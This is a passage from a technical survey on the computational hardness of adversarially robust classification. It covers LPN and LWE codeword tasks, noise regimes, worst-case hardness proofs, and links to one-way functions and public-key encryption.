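For polynomial $N$ this is $\lambda\sqrt{\log n/n}$, the range Bogdanov and colleagues quote for the algorithm. Recent results with more advice fit the same formula. *Solving the Shortest Vector Problem in $2^{0.6039n}$ Time via Mid-point Hessian* (2026) uses a decoder that reaches $\lambda n^{-1/3}$ with advice and running time of $2^{o(n)}$, matching the formula for $\log N=n^{1/3}$. In November 2026 *Gaussian Difference Dynamics* (2026) gave a decoder for any lattice that reaches a constant fraction of $\lambda$, but it needs advice and running time exponential in $n$. The same advice works for exponentially many targets.

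Those results hold for every lattice, but the LWE task uses random lattices, for which better advice might exist. Laarhoven (2026), in *Dual lattice attacks for bounded distance decoding, revisited*, analyses this kind of advice for random lattices. Earlier analyses assumed that the cosines for different dual vectors were independent, but Ducas and Pulles showed, in theory and in experiments, that this assumption can fail. Laarhoven proves a trade-off between the distance of the target and the time per query without assuming independence, and the trade-off agrees with the corrected prediction of Ducas and Pulles. The random lattices in the proof follow a different distribution from those of LWE, but this is the closest proven result to LWE with preprocessing.

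At $n=1024$, the lattice of the LWE task has dimension 32,768. It contains the vector with $q$ in one coordinate and zeros elsewhere, so the length $\lambda$ of its shortest nonzero vector is at most $q$. Ignoring constants, a decoder with polynomial-size advice works up to a distance of about $0.018q$ from the lattice. The adversary's noise has length about $1.8q$, which is about 100 times that distance.

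Whether a classifier needs an impractical amount of advice at this particular size is a separate question, and a rough calculation gives a less comfortable answer. For a check with $w$ entries equal to 1 or −1 and the rest 0, noise with standard deviation $q/100$ reduces the average cosine to

$$e^{-2\pi^2w/100^2}\approx e^{-w/507}.$$

The planted check from the trapdoor task has about 16,000 nonzero entries, which makes the average about $10^{-14}$. But counting vectors shows that a random matrix of this shape has checks with only about 6,700 nonzero entries, for which the average is about $1.7\cdot10^{-6}$. A vote of about a trillion such checks, each with an odd number of nonzero entries, should label 99% of the adversary's outputs correctly.

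This classifier exists, although nobody knows a feasible way to find the checks. It would take up about four petabytes, and a large computer could run it. This does not contradict Theorem 6.7, because the number of checks grows faster than any polynomial in $n$. But a designer who wants no practical classifier to exist needs $n$ larger than 1024. At $n=3000$, where an input takes up about half a megabyte, the same kind of vote would need about $2^{130}$ checks.

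## Which noise levels does each assumption cover?

With very little noise, a learner can find a robust classifier for the codeword task. With more noise, efficient robust classifiers still exist but learners cannot find them, and at the highest noise levels there are probably none. The boundaries between these ranges depend on the length of the code, what the designer has planted in it, and how hard LPN and LWE are.

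### The levels for LPN

The table lists the share of input bits that the adversary flips. Inputs have $8n$ bits except where the table mentions longer codes.

| Share of flipped bits | Can a learner find a robust classifier? | Does an efficient one exist? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to order $\log n/n$ | Yes | Yes | Prange's method, a proven algorithm |
| order $(\log n)^2/n$ | Not in polynomial time, as far as anyone knows | Yes, with planted checks or in long random codes | Best attack takes time $n^{O(\log n)}$; proven decoder with advice |
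| order $1/\sqrt n$ | No, if LPN is hard at this rate | Yes, with planted checks | Best attack takes time $2^{O(\sqrt n)}$; a worst-case proof from 2026 |
| from $1/\sqrt n$ to just below $1/\log n$ | No, if LPN is hard at a much lower rate | Yes, with sparser planted checks | The same proof, for part of the range |
| constant | No, if LPN is hard | No, if LPN with preprocessing is hard; yes in extremely long codes | Failed attacks; a worst-case proof for learning only |

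In the first row, the learner works out the code from clean samples and then decodes each input with Prange's method, trying both the input and its complement.

A "no" in the second column also applies at higher noise rates, because anyone can add noise to an input. For a random code with $8n$-bit inputs and no planted structure, nobody knows whether an efficient robust classifier exists at noise rates between order $\log n/n$ and a constant. Voting on parity checks fails at these rates, but the preprocessing assumption of Degwekar and colleagues covers only constant rates.

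### Sparser checks and a larger radius

In the trapdoor task, the number $t$ of ones in each hidden check and the radius $\varepsilon$ are both of order $\sqrt n$. The robustness proof only needs their product to satisfy

$$t\,\varepsilon\le\frac n3 ,$$

because $\varepsilon$ flips then change at most a third of the check outcomes. A designer can therefore choose any odd $t$ and get a radius of about $n/3t$, as long as no column of the check matrix has more than $t$ ones. Degwekar and colleagues do not state this trade-off, but it follows from their proof.

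With $t=n^{0.3}$, the radius is $n^{0.7}/3$, and the adversary can flip a fraction $n^{-0.3}/24$ of the bits, far more than $1/\sqrt n$ for large $n$. But LPN must then be hard at noise rate $n^{-0.7}/8$, because the hidden checks themselves serve as the noise that conceals them. This is a stronger assumption, and the known attacks at this noise rate take only $2^{O(n^{0.3})}$ time.

Denser checks instead make the adversary's noise sparser. With $t=n^{0.7}$, the radius falls to $n^{0.3}/3$, and that noise becomes the easier of the two to attack. In general, LPN has to be hard at the lower of the two rates, $t/8n$ and $\varepsilon/8n$. The lower rate is highest when $t$ and $\varepsilon$ are both of order $\sqrt n$, so the original choice needs the weakest assumption as $n$ grows.

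However, the original choice is wasteful at a fixed level of security. The last column gives $(4/3)^t/n$, the number of rounds of linear algebra that a learner needs to find a hidden check from clean samples.

| | $n$ | $t$ | One input | Radius | Share of bits | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 5.7 | 1,000,000 | 331 | 1 MB | 1000 | 1 in 8000 | $2^{117}$ |
| $t=n^{0.3}$, same size | 1,000,000 | 63 | 1 MB | 5291 | 1 in 1512 | 74 |
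| $t=n^{0.3}$, larger | 300,000,000 | 349 | 300 MB | 286,533 | 1 in 8376 | $2^{117}$ |
| Same $t$, smaller $n$ | 60,000 | 331 | 60 kB | 60 | 1 in 8000 | $2^{121}$ |

At the original size, the sparser checks multiply the radius by five but make the task easy to break. Restoring security takes inputs 300 times as long, and the classifier then tolerates no larger a share of flipped bits than before. The tolerated share is about $1/(24t)$ whatever $n$ is, and the number of rounds needed to find a check also depends almost entirely on $t$. Security of about $2^{117}$ rounds therefore limits the classifier to roughly one flip in 8000 bits.

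The last row keeps $t=331$ and shrinks everything else. An adversary who flips 60 random bits is still strong enough, because decoding the input directly takes about $4^{60}=2^{120}$ attempts. The megabyte inputs therefore come from tying $t$ to $\sqrt n$, and 60 kilobytes would be enough. A learner who receives the matrix exactly as the designer generated it can still use the easier attack, which takes only about $2^{48}$ rounds, close to the earlier figure.

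As the checks get sparser, the published bound on the column weights, $8n\cdot e^{-7t/24}$, stops being useful when $t$ falls to about $3.4\ln(8n)$, which is 54 for $n=1{,}000{,}000$. The designer could avoid this problem by redrawing the check matrix, but at $t\approx3.5\ln n$, or 48 here, a single round is enough to expose a hidden check. So $t$ has to grow faster than $\log n$. The radius then stays below order $n/\log n$, and the share of flips this method tolerates tends to zero, though it can do so very slowly.

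### Worst-case proofs for LPN

The older worst-case proofs for LPN use a method called smoothing. Suppose somebody wants to decode a noisy codeword $y=sA+e$ of an arbitrary code, and has an algorithm that solves LPN for random codes. They can pick a random vector $r$ with $w$ ones and compute

$$Ar\qquad\text{and}\qquad y\cdot r=s\cdot Ar+e\cdot r .$$

Adding $w$ of the original coordinates gives one coordinate of an LPN problem with the same secret. The new coordinate's column $Ar$ is the sum of the $w$ chosen columns of $A$, and its noise bit $e\cdot r$ is the sum of the matching noise bits. Repeating this gives as many coordinates as the LPN algorithm needs.

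For $Ar$ to be close to uniform, $r$ must have at least $2^n$ possible values. With $n=1000$ and a code of length one million, $r$ needs at least 66 ones. If the original noise rate is 0.1, the sum of 66 noise bits is 1 with probability 0.4999998, so the new problem is practically pure noise. If the original rate is 0.01, the new rate is a usable 0.37, but Prange's method solves the original problem in about 23,000 attempts.

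In 2019 Zvika Brakerski, Vadim Lyubashevsky, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Daniel Wichs found a narrow range in which the method still gives a hardness result. If decoding balanced codes is hard in the worst case at noise rate $(\log n)^2/n$, then LPN is hard at a rate of $\tfrac12-1/\mathrm{poly}(n)$. The assumption that decoding is hard is rather vulnerable, because Prange's algorithm takes only quasi-polynomial time at that rate, and balanced codes can be decoded in polynomial time with advice about the code.

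Yu and Zhang, in *Smoothing Out Binary Linear Codes and Worst-case Sub-exponential Hardness for LPN*, reached constant noise by starting from much longer codes. A code of length $2^{\Omega(\sqrt n)}$ has so many columns that about $\sqrt n$ ones in $r$ are enough, so noise of rate $1/\sqrt n$ grows only to a constant. They prove that constant-noise LPN takes time $2^{\Omega(\sqrt n)}$ if the worst-case problem at rate $1/\sqrt n$ takes that long even on codes of this length. Refuting this premise would require improving the exponent of the best known decoding algorithms by more than any constant factor. They also show that some of the evidence for LWE's hardness carries over to a version of LPN modulo a large prime, but the noise in that version replaces almost every coordinate with a random number.

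Choosing $r$ more cleverly is unlikely to extend smoothing to low noise. Pathegama and Barg (2024), in *Limitations of the decoding-to-LPN reduction via code smoothing*, showed that for some codes of length proportional to $n$, at constant noise, no distribution of $r$ both makes $Ar$ nearly uniform and keeps $e\cdot r$ usefully biased. The question remains open for longer codes and lower starting noise.

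### The win-win argument

Aggarwal and colleagues use far fewer ones in $r$, $w=n^\beta$ for a constant $\beta$ below 1. This leaves too few choices of $r$ for $Ar$ to be close to uniform. Efficient algorithms may still be unable to distinguish $Ar$ from uniform, in which case an efficient LPN solver would work on it.

Whether it does is itself a decoding question. Every vector $h$ of the dual code satisfies $Ah=0$. If $r$ is the noise on such a vector, then

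$$A(h+r)=Ar .$$

Recognising $Ar$ therefore amounts to recognising a noisy codeword of the dual code. This gives two cases for every matrix $A$:

- The LPN solver succeeds on matrices made of sparse combinations $Ar$ at least half as often as on uniform ones. Then one can use it to decode noisy codewords of the original code.
- The solver succeeds less than half as often. Then its success rate reveals whether a matrix is uniform. Replacing the columns one at a time, as in the proof for the planted LPN code, turns this into a test that recognises a single $Ar$.

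LPN is therefore hard if no pair of efficient algorithms covers every matrix in this way. Combining $n^\beta$ noise bits of rate $n^{-(\alpha+\beta)}$ gives noise of rate at most $n^{-\alpha}$, so the argument works for every constant $\alpha<1$, provided $\alpha+\beta<1$.

The new noise bits must be independent, but two of them are dependent if their vectors $r$ share a position. For an LPN problem with $N$ coordinates, Aggarwal and colleagues therefore start from codes of length $2N^2n^{2\beta}$, which keeps the expected number of overlapping pairs to at most $1/4$. For the few coordinates that overlap, the algorithm tries every possible value of the codeword bits and adds fresh noise. This step works only when the original noise is random, whereas the earlier smoothing proofs cover any noise pattern of limited weight.

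The theorem covers the $1/\sqrt n$ noise of the original trapdoor task and sparser checks with $n^c$ ones for any constant $c>0$, but not checks with only $(\log n)^2$ ones.

It is weak evidence about tasks of a realistic size. The best known algorithms take time $\exp(O(n^{1-\alpha-\beta}))$ for the original code and $\exp(O(n^\beta))$ for the dual, and an attacker can pick the easier of the two. For $\alpha=\tfrac12$, the best choice is $\beta=\tfrac14$, which makes both exponents of order $n^{1/4}$. At $n=1{,}000{,}000$, $n^{1/4}$ is about 32, whereas attacks on LPN itself have an exponent of order $\sqrt n$, which is 1000. One example in the paper uses $\beta=0.45$, which makes the smaller exponent of order $n^{0.05}$, or about 2.

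### Constant noise under a stronger assumption

The usual division into a public-key regime at noise $1/\sqrt n$ and a private-key regime at constant noise assumes only that LPN takes more than polynomial time. A stronger assumption makes public-key encryption possible at constant noise too. *Cryptography with auxiliary input and trapdoor from constant-noise LPN* (Yu and Zhang, 2016) constructs it by assuming that solving constant-noise LPN takes time $2^{\omega(\sqrt n)}$ (an exponent that grows faster than $\sqrt n$), even for an attacker with $2^{\sqrt n}$ coordinates. This assumption looks plausible, since the best known attacks take time $2^{\Omega(n/\log n)}$.

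Yu and Zhang's later worst-case theorem almost proves the required hardness. It gives $2^{\Omega(\sqrt n)}$, but the exponent must be larger by a factor that may grow arbitrarily slowly. They leave open whether a tighter proof can close this gap.

The same assumption gives a classification task that none of these papers describes. The task uses a random code of dimension $k$ and length $m=2^{\sqrt k}$, so $k=(\log_2m)^2$. The classes are again codewords and reversed codewords, and the adversary flips a small constant fraction of the bits. An efficient learner may take time polynomial in $m$, which is $2^{O(\sqrt k)}$, but under the assumption this is not enough time.

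But an efficient robust classifier exists. Even without planting, a code this long has parity checks with only $O(\log m)$ ones, because there are more than $2^k$ ways to choose that many columns. At a constant noise rate $\eta$, the bias of such a check is $(1-2\eta)^{O(\log m)}$, which is one over a polynomial in $m$, so a vote of polynomially many checks can detect it. The decoder of Bogdanov and colleagues, using checks with an odd number of ones, makes such a vote work for every choice of flips.

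For example, let $k=400$ and $m=2^{20}$, so an input takes up 131 kilobytes, and let the adversary flip a random tenth of the bits. About a million checks with 27 ones each fit into 70 megabytes and would label roughly 99% of the perturbed inputs correctly. Prange's method needs about $2\cdot10^{18}$ attempts for each input.

This does not contradict the claim that one task seems to have no efficient robust classifier, because that task's inputs are only $8n$ bits long. At constant noise, the kind of hardness a task has depends on the length of the code.

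### The levels for LWE

For LWE, the noise level is the size of the change in each coordinate. As before, $q=n^3$ and $m=n\log_2q+2n$. The last column refers to worst-case lattice problems, which become harder as the approximation factor shrinks.

| Size of the changes | Can a learner find a robust classifier? | Does an efficient one exist? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| below about $\sqrt n$ | Only for much longer inputs and changes with few possible values | Yes | Arora and Ge's attack; Regev's proof does not apply |
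| order $q/n^2$ | No, if LWE is hard | Yes, a single short check | Lattice problems with a factor of about $n^3$ |
| order $q/m$ | No, if LWE is hard | Yes, and up to order $q\sqrt{\log m/m}$ with advice | Lattice problems with a factor of about $n^2$ |
| constant fraction of $q$ | No, if LWE is hard | No, if LWE with preprocessing is hard | Lattice problems with a factor of about $n$, for learning only |

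The attack in the first row does not work on the classification task as it stands. For changes of −1, 0 and 1 at $n=1024$, it needs about 180 million coordinates, but an input has only 32,768. No other polynomial-time attack is known at that modulus, but a designer has no reason to use so little noise, since the trapdoor tolerates far more.

### A larger radius from many short checks

Theorem 6.8 gives a radius of only $q/4m$ because an adversary can choose up to $m$ changes that all push the sum of a single check in the same direction. With many different short checks, no single set of changes does this to all of them. A vote among the checks should therefore tolerate changes of size closer to $q/\sqrt m$ than to $q/m$.

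The cosine averages of Aharonov and Regev (2005), in *Lattice Problems in NP ∩ coNP*, make this precise. For any constant $c>0$, polynomial-length advice is enough to distinguish points within distance $d$ of an $m$-dimensional lattice from points farther away than $c\,d\sqrt{m/\log m}$. For LWE, the short dual vectors in the advice are short parity checks divided by $q$. The distance is Euclidean, so applying the theorem here takes three steps:

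1. If an adversary changes each of the $m$ coordinates by at most $\varepsilon$, a perturbed input of class 0 lies within $\varepsilon\sqrt m$ of the lattice.
2. The other class is far away. There are $q^n=2^{m-2n}$ shifted codewords, and comparing that number with the volume of a ball shows that almost certainly none of them is shorter than about $0.12\,q\sqrt m$.
3. The theorem can tell the classes apart if the second distance exceeds the first by a factor of $c\sqrt{m/\log m}$.

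Ignoring the small distance that the adversary can move inputs of class 1, this gives

$$\varepsilon\approx\frac{0.12}{c}\;q\,\sqrt{\frac{\log m}{m}} .$$

The radius is therefore of order $q\sqrt{\log m/m}$, which is larger than $q/4m$ by a factor of order $\sqrt{m\log m}$. Neither paper states this consequence for classification.

At a realistic size of $n=1024$, a list of about 50 million short checks gives a classifier that withstands any changes of up to $q/1000$, or about 1.07 million, which is 131 times the theorem's radius of 8192. The list takes up less than a terabyte because the entries of the checks are small numbers, but nobody knows a feasible way to find it.

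This radius is well beyond the range of the lattice decoders with advice, which work only up to a small fraction of $q$ in Euclidean distance. But a classifier doesn't have to find the nearest codeword, and the two classes are about $22q$ apart. For radii between order $q\sqrt{\log m/m}$ and a constant fraction of $q$, neither a general classifier nor an argument against one is known.

### Worst-case proofs for LWE

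Oded Regev introduced LWE in 2005 with a reduction from worst-case lattice problems. His *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography* (2024 version) proves that an efficient LWE solver would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating the length of the shortest nonzero vector in any $n$-dimensional lattice. If the errors have width $\alpha q$, the approximation factor is about $n/\alpha$, up to logarithmic factors. The proof requires a width of at least $2\sqrt n$, which is where the first row of the table ends.

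More noise makes $\alpha$ larger and the factor smaller, so each row has better support than the one before. The trapdoor task at $n=1024$ easily meets the condition, since its noise has a standard deviation of 1024 and $2\sqrt n$ is 64. In 2009 Chris Peikert replaced the quantum algorithm with an ordinary one, but his proof needs either a modulus exponential in $n$ or a less standard lattice problem.

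Even the best of these factors, about $n$, is above the order of $\sqrt n$. Aharonov and Regev showed that if these lattice problems were NP-hard to approximate within factors of that order or larger, NP would equal coNP. The support for LWE therefore rests on nobody having found a fast algorithm for these problems after decades of searching.

No worst-case proof for LPN or LWE supports the preprocessing assumptions. The proofs turn a worst-case problem into instances with fresh random matrices. A solver with preprocessing would need unlimited time to process each new matrix before it could solve the instance, and an efficient reduction cannot provide that time. The evidence that some tasks have no efficient robust classifier at all is therefore weaker than the evidence that learners cannot find one.

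## How much cryptography does such a task need?

LPN and LWE are specific conjectures, and the tasks with no efficient robust classifier rely on even more specialized versions of them, which allow preprocessing. Weaker assumptions are enough to make robust classification hard. But if an efficient program can generate the data, a task with no efficient robust classifier always yields some cryptography.

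### One-way functions are enough

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given $f(x)$ for a random $x$, any efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. Most of cryptography would be impossible without such functions, so their existence is close to the weakest assumption a cryptographer can make.

Cryptographers can build a pseudorandom function from any one-way function. This is a family of functions $F_k$, one for each secret key $k$. No efficient algorithm can distinguish $F_k$ from a completely random function, even if it can query the function at any points it chooses.

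Theorem 7.5 of Degwekar and colleagues combines a pseudorandom function with an error-correcting code. The function turns $n-1$ bits into one bit, and the code $C$ turns $n$ bits into $m$, where $m$ is proportional to $n$. The two classes are

$$D_0:\ \big(0,\ C(x,\,F_k(x))\big)\qquad\qquad D_1:\ \big(1,\ C(x,\,1-F_k(x))\big)$$

for random $x$. If $F_k(011)=1$, for example, $C(0111)$ belongs to class 0 and $C(0110)$ to class 1. The leading bit is the label bit of Bubeck and colleagues, which makes clean inputs trivial to classify.

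The robust classifier contains the key. It ignores the label bit, decodes the rest, recomputes $F_k(x)$ and checks whether the last bit of the message agrees. Since the decoder corrects any $m/8$ errors, the classifier withstands any $m/8$ flips, which is a million flips on inputs of eight million bits. At this length, the efficient classifier in the LPN task with planted checks withstands 1000 flips.

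The adversary only has to set the label bit to 0. Suppose a learner still produced classifiers with 51% accuracy under this attack. To find out whether an unknown function is $F_k$ or completely random, one could query it at random points, encode the answers as training data, and run the learner. One would then test the classifier on a fresh point $x$, flipping a coin to decide whether to reverse the function's value there. The classifier recovers the coin flip 51% of the time for $F_k$ but at most 50% of the time for a random function, whose value at a new point is independent of everything the learner has seen. With a million training samples and $n=128$, the chance that $x$ already appeared in the training data is below $10^{-32}$. The learner would therefore break the pseudorandom function.

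Slightly more than $n$ samples are enough to determine an $n$-bit key, because each sample typically rules out half of the remaining wrong keys. The obstacle is finding the key, which nobody knows how to do without something like an exhaustive search.

The radius can be larger still, because some codes correct almost $m/4$ errors. Beyond $m/4$, a decoder may have to return a short list of candidate messages. Degwekar and colleagues suggest using a pseudorandom function with $n$ output bits, so that a wrong candidate almost never contains a matching value. They expect this to raise the tolerance to nearly half the bits, but do not write out the construction.

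### A hard task without any assumption

Theorem 8.2 replaces $F_k$ with a fixed function $g$ that is average-case hard, meaning that no efficient program predicts $g(x)$ for random $x$ noticeably better than guessing. Unlike $F_k$, $g$ has no key that could be built into a classifier. An unbounded classifier can decode the input and compute $g(x)$, so it withstands $m/8$ flips. An efficient classifier would have to predict $g(x)$ once the adversary has erased the label bit, so no efficient robust classifier exists.

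Proving that such functions exist requires no unproven assumption, because there are far more functions than short programs. Suppose $n=100$ and $g$ is chosen completely at random. Any given program agrees with $g$ on more than a fraction $\tfrac12+2^{-25}$ of the $2^{100}$ inputs with probability at most $e^{-2^{51}}$. There are fewer than $2^{2^{25}+1}$ programs of up to $2^{25}$ bits (about four megabytes), so almost certainly none of them agrees with $g$ that often.

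This count ignores running time, so for a random $g$ the robust classifier must be enormous as well as slow. It has to contain something like the full table of $2^{100}$ values. A designer who wants a short program can instead choose the alphabetically first table that no small and fast program predicts. A short program can find that table by exhaustive search, although the search would take far too long to be practical.

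The drawback of avoiding assumptions is that nobody can generate the data. A short program that produced random pairs $(x,g(x))$ would determine $g$ completely, and there are far fewer short programs than functions $g$, so a typical $g$ has no such program.

Theorem 8.3 solves this problem with a one-way permutation, which is a one-way function $f$ that maps the $n$-bit strings onto themselves without collisions. It also uses a hard-core bit $b(x)$, a bit computed from $x$ that nobody can efficiently predict from $f(x)$. Class 0 encodes $(f(x),b(x))$, class 1 encodes $(f(x),1-b(x))$, and both again carry a label bit. Whoever generates the data picks $x$ first and computes $f(x)$ and $b(x)$ from it, but a classifier has to work out $b(x)$ from $f(x)$.

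A small example is $f(x)=2^x$ modulo 11, for $x$ from 1 to 10, with $b(x)=1$ if $x$ is greater than 5. For $x=8$, $2^8=256$ leaves remainder 3, so class 0 encodes $(3,1)$ and class 1 encodes $(3,0)$. Classifying either string means finding out whether the exponent that gives 3 is in the upper half of the range. With a suitable prime of thousands of digits in place of 11, nobody knows an efficient way to do this on an ordinary computer.

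The classes are disjoint because $f$ has no collisions. If two values of $x$ with different hard-core bits had the same $f(x)$, the same string could occur in both classes. But a permutation is not strictly necessary. Any one-way function is enough to build a pseudorandom generator. With a label bit added, the generator task of Bubeck, Lee and colleagues also has efficiently generated data and a computationally unbounded robust classifier, but no efficient robust classifier.

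In both cases the one-way function must resist every polynomial-size program, including those whose designers had unlimited time to study the function. Cryptographers often assume that one-way functions are this strong. So anyone who only wants a task without an efficient robust classifier does not need LPN or LWE with preprocessing.

### What LPN and LWE add

Degwekar and colleagues give three reasons for using LPN and LWE anyway. A learner can generate fresh samples of both classes, the difficulty comes from the perturbation instead of a hidden labelling rule, and the resulting task is more natural.

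In the pseudorandom-function task, a learner can repeat the samples it has seen, but for a new $x$ it can only guess which class a string belongs to. In the codeword tasks, it learns the whole code and so can generate new samples. The two recipes differ in this way, but other tasks with a label bit also let a learner generate samples. In the one-way permutation task, anyone can do so because $f$ and $b$ are public.

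Any public-key encryption scheme also gives a task with an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn. Let an input of class $y$ consist of the label bit $y$, followed by an error-correcting encoding of both the public key and an encryption of $y$. A learner can read the public key from a single sample and then encrypt as many bits as it likes. Whoever holds the secret key can decode and decrypt despite $m/8$ flips, but a learner cannot decrypt once an adversary overwrites the label bit. Degwekar and colleagues do not describe this task, which undermines their first reason because LPN at noise rate $1/\sqrt n$ gives public-key encryption. The same assumption therefore yields a task with fresh samples and a much larger radius, if one accepts a label bit.

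| Task | Assumption | Label bit | Flips withstood | Efficient robust classifier | Learner can generate samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-case hard function | none | yes | $m/8$ | does not exist | no |
| One-way permutation | one-way permutations | yes | $m/8$ | does not exist | yes |
| Pseudorandom function | one-way functions | yes | $m/8$ | exists, hard to learn | no |
| Encrypted label | public-key encryption | yes | $m/8$ | exists, hard to learn | yes |
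| Code with planted checks | LPN at rate $1/\sqrt n$ | no | order $\sqrt m$ | exists, hard to learn | yes |
| Random code, more noise | LPN with preprocessing | no | a constant share | does not exist | yes |

(Where no efficient robust classifier exists, the number of flips refers to an unbounded one. The LWE tasks follow the same pattern as the last two rows, with small changes to every coordinate in place of flips.)

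The codeword tasks don't need the label bit, because clean codewords are easy to classify and only the noise makes them hard. Without that bit, the other tasks would be too hard to classify even in their clean versions.

The claim that the codeword tasks are more natural is harder to assess, and Degwekar and colleagues call it subjective. They argue that people were trying to distinguish noisy codewords from random strings long before anyone asked about robust classifiers. The classification task differs slightly in comparing codewords with reversed codewords, but this problem also occurs in practice. A radio receiver for certain two-phase signals can lock on to the signal upside down, which reverses every bit, and can use the code to detect the mistake.

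A radio engineer, however, would choose a code that is easy to decode. Only a cryptographer would build a random-looking code with secret sparse checks. The clean data are also unrealistic, because every training input satisfies the parity checks exactly, and the learner relies on this. If each training input contained a few hundred random flips, no parity check would hold on all of them and elimination would fail. So the codeword tasks seem more natural than the alternatives, but not much like data that anyone collects.

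*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) reports that learning a robust classifier efficiently is sometimes hard even for simple, natural problems. One example is monotone conjunctions, rules such as "bits 3, 7 and 9 are all 1", which are easy to learn without an adversary. But the paper suggests that the definition of robustness may be too strict, because it requires a classifier to be correct on an entire ball around a point. This result does not provide the universal, efficient adversary that the codeword tasks have, so it is not evidence that their kind of hardness is common in natural settings.

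### From a hard task back to one-way functions

Theorem 9.1 goes in the opposite direction and derives a one-way function from a hard task. Suppose that a task has a classifier, possibly a very slow one, that is robust on at least 90% of each class, and that a single efficient adversary $P$ limits every efficient learner to an accuracy of at most 60%. Let $D_0'$ and $D_1'$ be the distributions of $P(x)$ for inputs $x$ from the two classes.

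These distributions are statistically far apart. The robust classifier outputs 1 on at least 90% of $D_1'$ and at most 10% of $D_0'$, so their statistical distance is at least 0.8. But efficient algorithms can tell them apart with at most 60% accuracy. Accuracy here is one half plus half the difference between how often an algorithm outputs 1 on the two distributions, so that difference is at most 0.2.

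The one-way function comes from the program that generates a perturbed input. The program takes a string of random bits, uses one of them as the label $b$ and the others to draw $x$ from $D_b$ and choose the perturbation, and outputs $P(x)$. The program is efficient, so this function is easy to compute. Anyone who could recover the random bits from the output would also recover $b$, and so classify the input. In the LPN task with planted checks, no perturbed input can come from both classes, so any string of random bits that produces the output reveals the label. In general the classes may overlap slightly, and an inverter might return bits that produce the output but contain the wrong label. Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby showed in 1989 how to handle this case by constructing an ordinary one-way function from any function for which it is hard to find a *random* input that produces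 a given output.

Degwekar and colleagues invoke a theorem from Goldreich's *A Note on Computational Indistinguishability* (1990). Goldreich showed that pseudorandom generators exist exactly when there are two efficiently generated distributions that are far apart but computationally indistinguishable. He proved this by counting entropy, the average number of random bits that a distribution really contains.

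Suppose the program uses 100 random bits, and the pair of label and perturbed input contains 60 bits of entropy. Then seeing the pair leaves about 40 bits of the program's randomness undetermined. We then run the program many times and output all the pairs, together with a hash (a scrambled summary) of all the random bits used. If the hash is slightly shorter than 40 bits per run, it is close to uniformly random given the pairs.

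Next, replace every label with a fresh coin flip. No efficient algorithm notices, because noticing would require classifying the perturbed inputs. But the entropy goes up. If a classifier gets 99% of the perturbed inputs right, the original label adds at most 0.08 bits to what the input already reveals, whereas a coin flip adds a full bit. Each run now contributes about $60.92+40=100.92$ bits. So the real output, made from 100 random bits per run, is indistinguishable from something with more than 100 bits of entropy per run. A second hash turns this surplus into a pseudorandom generator, whose output is longer than its seed. (Goldreich's argument requires the advantage of efficient algorithms to be negligible, as in the definitions of hardness used here. The weaker constants of Theorem 9.1 need an additional amplification step.)

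As printed, Theorem 9.1 omits the condition that an efficient program can generate the data, although the paper's overview mentions it. The condition is essential because without it the theorem would apply to the task from Theorem 8.2 and imply that one-way functions exist unconditionally, which would prove that P and NP are different. Goldreich likewise notes that pairs of distributions that are far apart but indistinguishable exist unconditionally if they don't have to be efficiently generated.

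The proof must also handle a randomly chosen task, whereas Goldreich's theorem concerns two fixed distributions. To do this, one can add a set of labelled training samples to each perturbed input. An efficient algorithm still cannot classify the input, because it could have drawn those samples itself. An unbounded algorithm can classify it if there are enough samples to determine a robust classifier. If $k$ bits describe the task, there are at most $2^k$ tasks, so a number of samples proportional to $k$ is enough by the sample bound of Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn.

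For data that an efficient program can generate, one-way functions are both sufficient and necessary for tasks whose efficient robust classifiers are hard to learn. The same holds for tasks that have no efficient robust classifier, if the one-way functions also resist programs with advice. This is the basis for the "win-win" in the title of the paper by Degwekar and colleagues: either learning a robust classifier is feasible, or the task is useful to cryptographers.

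### When the task is an encryption scheme

The LPN task with planted checks gives more than a one-way function. It is a version of the public-key encryption scheme that Michael Alekhnovich proposed in 2003. *On Public Key Encryption from Noisy Codewords* describes the original scheme, which in the notation of the classification task works as follows:

1. The recipient draws a random matrix $A$ with $n$ rows and $2n$ columns, a random codeword $sA$, and a noise vector $e$ with slightly fewer than $\sqrt n$ ones. The secret key is $e$, and the public key is $A$ together with $sA+e$.
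2. To encrypt a 0, the sender picks a random vector $y$ whose inner product with every row of $A$ and with $sA+e$ is zero, and adds fresh sparse noise $\tilde e$. To encrypt a 1, the sender picks a uniformly random string.
3. The recipient computes the inner product of the ciphertext with $e$. For an encrypted 0, $y$ drops out and leaves $e\cdot\tilde e$, which is almost always 0 because two such sparse vectors seldom overlap. For an encrypted 1, the result is a fair coin flip.

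A single ciphertext is not enough to determine the bit, because the coin also shows 0 half the time. The sender therefore encrypts the same bit repeatedly.

The public key is the matrix $H$ of the classification task, except that its lower half has only one row. An encrypted 0 is a perturbed input of class 0. Degwekar and colleagues use $n$ hidden checks instead of one, and for the other class they use a reversed codeword instead of a random string.

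These changes remove the decryption errors. *On Public Key Encryption from Noisy Codewords* proves that, modulo 2, schemes that decrypt with a single inner product cannot avoid errors. The classification task instead takes a vote among $n$ checks, and the vote is correct for every noise vector the adversary can add. This requires a much larger public key, two terabytes at $n=1{,}000{,}000$.

One could try to turn any hard task into public-key encryption in the same way. To send the bit $b$, the sender draws an input from $D_b$ and applies the adversary's perturbation, and the recipient decrypts with an efficient robust classifier. Degwekar and colleagues name two ingredients that a general task lacks:

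- The sender needs fresh samples from both classes. In the pseudorandom-function task, only somebody with the key can produce them, and that person can also decrypt.
- The recipient needs to generate the task together with its robust classifier. This is impossible if the task comes from nature and nobody knows the classifier.

The failure of the pseudorandom-function task is unsurprising, because the task needs only one-way functions, and Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich showed in 1989 that the usual proof methods cannot derive public-key encryption from those alone. LPN at rate $1/\sqrt n$ is a stronger assumption because it does give public-key encryption, and LWE gives still more. *Worst-Case Hardness for LPN and Cryptographic Hashing via Code Smoothing* describes the primitives known from LWE as a "dizzying array", whereas LPN gave essentially one-way functions, public-key encryption and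 whatever follows from them.

### Adversaries that adapt to the classifier

Theorem 9.1 requires the same adversary for all classifiers. If the adversary may query the classifier before choosing a perturbation, the distribution of perturbed inputs changes with the classifier, so there is no single pair of distributions to which Goldreich's theorem could apply. Degwekar and colleagues do not know whether tasks with only adaptive adversaries imply one-way functions.

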